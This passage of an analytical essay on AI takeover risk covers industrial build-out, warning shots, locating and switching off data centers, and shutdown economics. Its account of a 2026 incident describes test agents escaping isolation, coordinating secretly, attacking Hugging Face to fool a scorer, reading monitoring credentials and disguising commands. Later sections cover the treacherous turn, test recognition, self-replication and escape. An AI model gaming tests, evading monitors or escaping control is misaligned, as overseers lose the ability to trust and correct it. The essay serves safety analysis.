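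*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that microscopic machines would suit a hostile AI because they would be hidden, whereas people could see ordinary robot factories going up and attack them before they were finished. The AI might need only a few weeks to obtain the DNA and a few days for the first copies. The same post sketches a slower plan without nanotechnology, in which an AI secretly takes over one country, spends around a year building robots there, and attacks the others. Such an industry would be hard to hide, since the post concedes that it might have to grow as large as the whole world economy. A year looks far too short for all of this, given the build times above.

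Living cells are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's idea, because they are microscopic, copy themselves, and build complicated structures from common materials. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee thought such machines might take decades to develop, but Cotra found it hard to give this path to self-sufficiency a very low probability.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that an AI might breed huge numbers of fly-like creatures and merge them into large animals that build factories. A fruit fly population can double its total weight every one to three days, and metamorphosis rearranges a body into a different form. But nobody knows how to do the merging. At one doubling every three days, a kilogram of flies would become a million tonnes in 90 days, but they would have to eat far more than a million tonnes of food.

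Energy limits nanotechnology too. Binder argues that tiny machines that store power overnight and send it long distances would face much the same storage and transmission constraints as ordinary ones, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of a few days if they generated and used power in the same place. Algae can double every couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity or form strong, lasting structures.

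An AI that killed everyone with an engineered organism would still need a way to maintain and replace its accelerators, and building a self-sufficient industry to do that is much harder than making the weapon. People could also make the organism harder to produce, because companies that make DNA can check orders and refuse suspicious ones. This helps only if every company does it and can recognise a dangerous sequence that nobody has seen before.

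If this shortcut works, people may have only weeks to intervene and see no sign of it during that time. It would be wrong to assume it will work, though, because no one has built even a simple machine of the kind it requires.

### If people build it themselves

This section has so far assumed that the AI must build its industry against the wishes of people who might stop it, but companies and governments may build it first. They would buy robots to save on wages, and build factories and power stations because AI was profitable. A misaligned AI could help with this openly, and nobody would see a reason to interfere.

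Binder thinks this is close to inevitable once AI can do the work. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next, and if America gave them up, China would gain a much larger industrial base. To prevent this, every country would have to refuse the robots for as long as the technology existed, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." With output doubling each year, a country that started two years before an otherwise equal rival would produce four times as much. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

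The early years might also be good for many workers. Binder expects investors to compete for construction crews and machinery, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. 80,000 Hours expects wages to rise in jobs that AI can't yet do. Anyone who proposed halting the build-out then would be asking workers and investors to give up rising incomes because of a danger they couldn't see.

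This is a strong reply to the claim that slow construction gives people years to act. Even if the doublings take years, they may be over before the AI does anything hostile. On Denain and Rivière's figures, a boom that began at the end of 2027 could put five to ten million humanoids a year on the market by the end of 2030. An AI that made its first hostile move in 2031 might need one more doubling, or none. The years of construction would have helped people only if they had taken precautions before they had a clear reason to.

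But an AI wouldn't automatically control the robots that companies own. If there were 10 million robots and it could command only 5 percent of them, it would be more than four doublings short of 10 million unless it could take over the rest. How easily it could do that would depend on whether they all ran on its software, whether manufacturers used separate systems, and whether a nearby worker could switch a robot off by hand. These design choices might preserve more of people's leverage over the AI than slowing production by a year, and would probably cost the owners less.

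Companies would also leave some jobs to people. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before companies needed more workers. The whole boom could therefore happen while people kept essential jobs. A chipmaker has a financial reason to automate work that holds up production, but a small mine would gain little by replacing its last fifty employees. An AI that relied on the commercial build-out might own most of what it needed and still have to pay for robots at thousands of such sites, where they made little business sense.

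## Whether failures would show in time

When companies build robots and power stations for profit, the construction alone gives people little reason to intervene. But optimists expect misaligned AI systems to do visible harm while they are still too weak to win, and expect people to tighten their controls in response. AI systems broke into real organisations' computers in 2026, so we can check how quickly people noticed and what they did about it.

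### Why weaker systems should fail first

This expectation depends on AI improving without large jumps. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first, and it will already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate, so AI would already have changed the world a great deal before people faced the most dangerous systems.

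If an AI that can take over is only slightly more capable than the one before it, the earlier one is probably misaligned in similar ways and can do nearly as much damage. It might try to take over, fail, and alert everyone to the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that similar technology has similar effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, physicists had a pile that was almost critical, but it produced hardly any power. He also notes that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a small change to an ape's brain made a huge range of skills possible, and that a small change to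 an AI might do the same.

Even if Christiano is right, the warnings might not leave much time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab whose AI could replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

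If people took ten weeks to discover and disclose a failure, Davidson's figures imply that AI would become able to do about another 5 percent of jobs in that time. By Cotra and Piper's figures, ten weeks would be at least a fifth of the time before vastly superhuman AI arrives.

### What a failure has to do

A failure is a useful warning only if it happens while the AI is weak enough for people to recover. Somebody then has to notice it and work out its cause, and developers or governments have to change what they do before much stronger systems arrive. If each of these four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed would be only about 41 percent. But people may get several chances, and missing one failure does little harm if another follows while AI is still weak.

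### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had worked out how to generate the answers, but believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the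 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI dated the agents' first message to 12 May, when one of them left a note on an internal software server asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May, but in early July the leaders who handled security incidents still didn't understand the significance of this activity.

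On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded linked it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the security holes it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild and had a new message board later the same day.

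They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection only after a separate alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own network.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
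| First message between agents, 12 May | An OpenAI team sees such activity, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| The team's observation, about 26 May | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| First security alert, 27 June | OpenAI begins shutting down ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts off access, 13 July | 2 days |
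| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 10 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish full reports, 26 August | 46 days |
| First message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 10 weeks |

People had enough information to prevent the attack. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before it, and the staff who investigated knew that agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been, but they failed to judge how serious this was.

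The agents moved much faster than the people. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide might use such credentials to keep people from seeing what it was doing.

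OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the software might do worse on a failure that nobody had seen before.

### Breaches at other companies

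Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack led them to check their own records. If so, one visible failure can expose others, but it also means these breaches went unnoticed or unreported until the companies had a reason to look.

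### Finding the cause

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had assumed the same. The public correction, that the models were trying to fool the scorer, came 36 days later. The mistake mattered because a company that thinks its agents want the answers will hide the answers better, which does nothing to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

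Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand transcripts. They discovered only on the second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples they saw were small, but a shorter investigation might have missed them.

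OpenAI has since named several likely causes. Its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and its agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also believes that the agents' secret messages came from its training for teamwork. These explanations are plausible, but the company says only that the rewarded cheating may have contributed.

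The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry in which outside researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes dealt with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The inquiry would also need OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI let the investigators in and gave them a great deal of data, but it could redact non-public information. Their work also didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

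### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has paused some of its training and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in tests where they can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses a weakness, since the staff who answered the June alert let the run continue. It will work less well if false alarms are common and staff get used to dismissing them.

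### Two ways to read the incidents

On an optimistic reading, events went roughly as the argument from continuous progress predicts. AI systems did something alarming while people could still stop them, several organisations investigated, and at least one company changed its rules. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot".

On the pessimistic reading, people were lucky that the agents made so little effort to hide from them. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the automated scorer. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models, weaken security and gradually take control of the company's AI development. She isn't sure that people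 will get another warning this clear.

Her six-month forecast is a personal judgement that the incident can't confirm, but the delays support her more general worry. Agents that weren't seriously hiding from people kept finding ways to communicate for ten weeks before the public heard about it, and agents that did hide could presumably keep this up for longer.

A large conspiracy would still be vulnerable, because every copy would have to keep the plan secret and a single dissenter could expose it by telling a person. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, although over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined in.

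### An AI that waits

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more basic problem, which he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI that expects people to stop it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Its good behaviour would reassure people just as it was becoming dangerous.

Yudkowsky uses the same idea against the argument from continuous progress. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing does nothing wrong, because the other 5 percent would get it caught. Once it can hide everything, it acts. Its behaviour therefore changes suddenly even if its ability to hide improves smoothly.

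Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5 percent chance of success if it acts now and a 50 percent chance if it waits until it is stronger. It would do better to wait if it has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving until then with its goals intact. A developer that often retrained or replaced its models could push that chance below 10 percent, and the AI would then do better to act early, when it would probably fail.

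But an AI might not mind being replaced if it expected its successors to share its goals. Several of the Hugging Face agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the others, which is weak evidence of this attitude.

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents weren't following a long plan of this kind. They wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning. The incidents therefore show that impulsive or short-sighted systems fail visibly, but they show much less about patient ones.

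### Models that recognise tests

Companies look for misalignment mainly by testing, so a patient AI would have to know when it was being tested to stay hidden. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test. Some found the research paper describing it and spent days planning around its scoring rules, which OpenAI calls metagaming. They were wrong about the details, since OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had found the answer.

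In this case, recognising the test made the agents behave worse because they cared about their score. A model that cared about being released would have a reason to behave better in a test than afterwards. Either way, behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone recorded it. Future models may learn to disguise theirs, because their training data could include public reports on how investigators caught these agents. Companies can make tests more realistic and monitor models in ordinary use, but they can't safely test what a model would do with a real opportunity to take over.

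### Repairs that remove only the symptom

OpenAI's first repair, in early July, closed particular holes in a server but left the models unchanged, including one that OpenAI had trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. That model's agents soon found other holes.

OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. But the models would still have the tendency without that setup, and someone who stole their weights could run them that way.

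OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models that stop safely or report that a task is broken. This could remove the cause of the misbehaviour, or it could teach a model to avoid only the misbehaviour that its graders can detect. The two results would look the same in any test that used those graders. Researchers could look for a difference using tests that played no part in the training, as long as the model couldn't recognise them as tests.

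### Warnings and economic growth

Christiano expects people to be alert partly because AI will already be transforming the economy. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up, and thinks growth is a poor guide to how much warning people will get. He would rather ask directly whether smaller failures come first, how worried people are, and how many different AI systems and projects there are.

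He gives two scenarios in which economic growth doesn't reflect how much warning people get. In one, companies take years to put new AI to work, so the economy still looks normal when a misaligned AI neutralises its opponents, although people have had plenty of warnings by then. In the other, a government and a technology company take over the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy. Growth then rises gradually, as Christiano predicts, even though the decisive moment came early and with little warning.

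Kokotajlo also suggests that AI could make persuasion so effective that people find it much harder to agree on what is true. A public, well-documented failure might then change nothing, because too many people believed a convincing story about why it didn't matter.

The incidents of 2026 came while world output was nowhere near doubling in four years. This supports Kokotajlo's view that economic growth is a poor warning sign, but it is also good news, because people were warned before any economic boom. Whether the point of no return has passed depends partly on how strongly people could still react. If another incident could frighten governments into shutting the systems down, and the shutdown would work, that point has not passed, however much influence the AI has gained.

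## Whether large data centers can be found and switched off

After a bad enough incident, governments might decide to shut down a misaligned AI, which would require finding the computers running it. Developers train the most advanced systems in a small number of enormous buildings that outsiders can recognise in satellite photographs, which makes the search easier. But a finished model can run on far less hardware than it took to train, so closing those buildings might not stop every copy.

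### Why developers build such large sites

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Thousands of accelerators each work through different examples, calculate how the numbers should change, and combine their results before the next round. For a model with a trillion numbers, one round of changes might take up 2 terabytes. Sending that over a fast home internet connection (one gigabit a second) would take about four and a half hours, and 100,000 rounds would take about fifty years. Accelerators in the same building have much faster links and divide the transfer among themselves, so a round takes seconds.

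Developers have begun linking distant sites to train models together, and researchers have found ways for sites to exchange results much less often during training. These methods may eventually make it practical to train on scattered hardware, though each location would probably still need enough accelerators to hold the whole model. For now, developers keep building bigger sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

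According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to one of Elon Musk's companies, could draw 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could draw 824 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

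### Who owns the accelerators

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than the buildings that house it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

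No single data center holds much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That is about a twentieth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the stock in July 2026. A government trying to switch off most of the world's AI computing would have to close many sites, but it could start by giving orders to five companies.

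Most of the hardware is also in two countries. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, by Epoch AI's count, so an agreement between the two governments could have covered about nine-tenths of it. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, though that figure comes from a different dataset and leaves out smuggled chips. The two countries' combined share may fall, since Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028.

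The companies that develop the most advanced models mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six sites with three different owners, and Anthropic also rents from Google. Stopping every copy of Anthropic's models would therefore require several companies to act at about the same time. But a cloud company can close one customer's account without cutting power to anyone else, which is much less destructive than shutting down the site.

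An AI that lost its developer's machines could try to rent or steal computing power elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably goes to customers other than the leading developers, although those developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

### How outsiders find a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers locate large data centers. They begin with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, and sometimes have little more than the name of a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found some likely buildings. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

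From above, a data center looks like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Observers can estimate its size from the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that accelerators use turns into heat. At one Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. An estimate based on the water flow given in a permit was almost exactly the same.

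Permits are often the best evidence of what a company plans to build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs a permit for them, and the permit documents list their number and power. The researchers also use grid operators' reports of large new customers and sometimes thermal drone images, which help show whether a site is running.

These power estimates are inexact but good enough to identify a target. About 80 percent should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. The researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Wisconsin site, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its accelerators with no obvious fans outside.

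The method also works abroad, though officials in many countries publish fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

A list of these sites would still be far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. By December, its researchers estimated that their data covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in sites that use less than 100 MW, which are harder to find. A government could find more sites than outside researchers can, because it can order chip makers to hand over sales records and order utilities to name their largest customers.

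Satellite images also can't show which software is running. A site may serve many customers at once, and Epoch AI often doesn't know who they are or how much each one uses. No one is now trying very hard to hide the buildings. A government that wanted a secret site could bury it or disguise it as a factory, but it would still have to bring in hundreds of megawatts of electricity and get rid of the heat.

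### Plans that rely on concentration

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could regulate AI more easily through hardware than through data or algorithms. Accelerators are physical objects that only a few companies can make and that officials can count and withhold, whereas people can copy an algorithm in seconds and hide it on a memory stick. A lot of later work on slowing or stopping AI builds on this argument.

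Some of that work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries build an Off Switch: the inspectors, laws, agreements and technical controls they would need to stop advanced AI development together whenever they decided to. Barnett and Scher hope countries would then use it to begin a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that might last decades while researchers learned how to make AI safe.

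Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should want an Off Switch. That is reasonable, because a government that never used it would lose only the money spent building it and some privacy and commercial secrecy. But very little of the Off Switch exists. Their agenda lists about 400 open research questions, including how inspectors could tell whether a known data center was breaking a Halt, and how much computing they would need to monitor during one. They concede that a Halt would be difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy".

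In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that needs less cooperation. They argued that countries could deter each other from racing to build a dominant AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

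Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would stay stable. Each country has to be able to see its rivals' progress and damage their projects. A project's security would therefore need to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough to let foreign spies in. Training that needs many thousands of accelerators in one place probably meets these conditions today, but better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change that. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a Halt, though these ratings are only their own judgement.

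The threat also gives countries a reason to bury their data centers or split them up, which would make it harder to carry out. Because it is aimed at governments, it might persuade one not to start a training run, but it would do little about a misaligned model that had already finished training, especially if its developer hadn't noticed anything wrong. An attack on a data center would come too late if someone had already copied the weights elsewhere.

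### How much hardware one copy needs

After training, running a model (inference) requires only enough accelerators to hold its weights and do the calculations for each task. Developers rarely disclose the sizes of leading models. A model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up 1 terabyte, and one with ten trillion weights compressed to half a byte each would take up 5 terabytes.

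A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. The smaller model would barely fit on one server, and it also needs working memory for each job, so two servers would be more practical. The larger model would need about six.

Epoch AI's projection puts New Carlisle at about 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. One percent of that is 8,200, or about 1,025 servers of this kind. The table assumes that each copy of the weights can handle fifty jobs at once, which would leave roughly 25 to 35 gigabytes of working memory for each job.

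| Size of the weights | Servers per copy | Copies on 1% of the site | Jobs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2 | About 510 | About 25,000 |
| 5 terabytes | 6 | About 170 | About 8,500 |

These figures are rough because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own accelerators, and H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, not memory. But even the lower figure is about seven times the number of agents that took part in the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

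The same 1 percent would be almost useless for training. If the whole site could train a new model in three months, 1 percent of it would take 25 years. Closing the largest sites would therefore stop a misaligned AI from training a much larger successor and would greatly reduce the number of copies, but thousands of agents might keep working.

Those servers would also be much harder to find than New Carlisle. At about 10 kW each, they would use around 10 MW in total, and Epoch AI's researchers find data centers hard to spot below 100 MW. They would make up about 0.04 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A single copy of the larger model would use 60 kW, about as much as fifty American homes, and could sit in an ordinary office building. People would have to control nearly every accelerator in the world to stop the AI from running at all, but they could concentrate on the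 big sites if they only wanted to stop it from growing.

### Whether AI can copy itself

An AI could run on those servers only if its weights were moved there, and in many takeover scenarios the AI moves them itself. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites a 2024 METR threat model as one account of an AI that spreads over the internet and coordinates its copies.

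In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on the separate skills they would need to replicate themselves, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best models could do many of the steps, at least against simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication. Those results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since, so the tests don't show that current systems are unable to replicate themselves.

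The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can already break into another company's servers. Moving a model is harder. The AI has to reach its own weights, which developers guard more closely than a test environment, and then send out a very large file. Five terabytes would take about eleven hours over a one-gigabit connection. A developer that limited and monitored outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing the transfer, unless the AI already controlled the monitoring.

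A misaligned AI might not need to escape on its own. A spy or criminal could steal the weights and run them without knowing the model was misaligned. Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, people would face thousands of copies from the first day.

### Would scattered copies be weak?

People who think the concentration of computing power still protects us can reply that an AI driven out of the large data centers would be much less dangerous. Vermeer, for example, argues that an escaped AI might have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices" and fight their owners' defences, while people could give their own AI systems whole data centers.

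If an AI had 8,200 accelerators and people had about 20 million, people would have more than 2,000 times as many. The AI would lose machines whenever an owner noticed strange network traffic or an unexplained electricity bill. Most household computers don't have nearly enough memory for a frontier model, and splitting the model across many homes would make it very slow. The AI would probably have to find servers, and people would have far fewer of those to check than household computers.

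The reply is fairly strong against an AI that has to steal all its computing power, but weaker against one that can rent servers, since a customer with a few dozen servers looks like thousands of other small businesses. Cloud companies could demand better proof of identity from customers, but this works only if nearly all of them do it, in nearly every country.

People would also lose much of their advantage if they closed all the large data centers, because their own AI systems run there too, including any they use to search for the hidden copies. They would do better to remove the misaligned model from those machines and keep the hardware running, but then they would have to be sure that it was gone and that the systems replacing it were trustworthy.

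How much the weakness matters depends on what the AI had achieved before people drove it out. If it had only just escaped, it would have to build up influence from a few hundred servers. If it already had allies in government, control of a company, or a finished design for a weapon, it might need very little computing to carry on. Scattered copies could also wait for people to reopen the data centers, since the owners would be very keen to do so.

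### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer, the scientist who led RAND's work on extinction, examined what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an immediate catastrophic threat. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. He looked at three options that might have worldwide reach and that one country could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

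The most violent way to switch off data centers is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates a sudden electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic parts. But Vermeer notes that a metal-sided building without windows cuts the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be built in ways that offer similar protection. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

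A single warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between explosions while the atmosphere recovered. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might fire back. The pulses would probably seriously damage the power grid and the communications people needed to fight the AI, while an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that if authorities knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power there.

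Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, and it might stop the AI from spreading further. Vermeer considers three ways to do it. In one, the companies that run the internet's backbone would stop telling other networks where to send data. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the American government would need control of nearly all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

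Officials could instead shut down the top level of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run it, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be more manageable. Most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many computers store recent answers. After that, people would struggle to find anything online, but an AI could save the addresses and use them directly.

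Cutting the physical connections would be harder to get around. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest would still flow through satellites, private networks and smaller exchanges.

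Such a partial shutdown might be more useful for slowing the AI's spread than for disrupting its plans. At 10 megabits a second, a 5-terabyte model would take about 46 days to copy, but existing copies could coordinate with short text messages, which need very little bandwidth. Any shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that search without the internet.

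The last option is to use other AI programs against the misaligned AI. Vermeer describes two types. Digital vermin, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the misaligned AI needed. A hunter/killer AI would search for the misaligned AI's copies and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. Digital vermin would have to change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them, which would also make them hard for people to clean up afterwards. A built-in way to switch them off would help, but the AI might discover it and use it first. A hunter/killer AI may lose to an unrestricted opponent if people restrict it tightly, but without those restrictions it may become a second AI that they can't control.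 It would have whole data centers to run on, and Vermeer suggests that this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

He considers using the three together, with a pulse as the last resort, but warns that even this might not be enough. He therefore mainly emphasizes preventing the situation.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a particularly hard case. He assumes an AI that may already be all over the world and can survive without human maintainers, and he considers only what one country could quickly do alone. An AI would be easier to stop earlier in a takeover if it still ran mostly in known buildings and needed technicians to repair them. Vermeer left out local measures, such as disconnecting a data center from the grid, but expects them to be an important part of any real response.

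He also argues that countries could do much more if they had planned together beforehand. RAND has begun rehearsing the American side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A joint plan would have to settle which officials in each country could order a shutdown, which sites they would close first, and how they would reach one another if the internet was down.

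## Whether anyone would bear the cost of switching AI off

Officials could know where a misaligned AI runs, have the authority to shut it down, and still leave it on. Companies, hospitals and government offices might all be using the same system, and a shutdown would hurt them immediately. The officials would have to accept that harm before they could be sure anything was wrong.

### When switching off pays

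Switching an AI off pays, on average, if

p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability that the AI is attempting a takeover, q is the probability that the shutdown works, L is the loss that a working shutdown would prevent, and C is the loss that the shutdown itself would cause.

Suppose the shutdown is certain to work (q = 1) and the takeover would cost $10 trillion, roughly a month of the world's output. If switching the AI off costs $10 billion, it is worth doing whenever p is above 0.1 percent. If it costs $1 trillion, p has to be above 10 percent. A less reliable shutdown needs stronger evidence to justify it. If the $1 trillion shutdown has an even chance of working, it is worth doing only when p is above 20 percent, and if it has a one in ten chance, it is never worth doing.

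An irreversible takeover could cost far more than $10 trillion. If it killed all 8 billion people, and we valued each life at only $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. A $1 trillion shutdown would then be worth its cost if it had more than a one in 8,000 chance of preventing that loss.

With losses that large, the rule nearly always favours shutdown, which makes it hard to follow. People who switched AI off whenever p reached one in 8,000 would do so about 8,000 times for each real takeover attempt, at a total cost of nearly seventy years of world output. They would presumably stop responding to alarms long before that. The practical obstacles are disagreement over p, disagreement over who pays, and delay.

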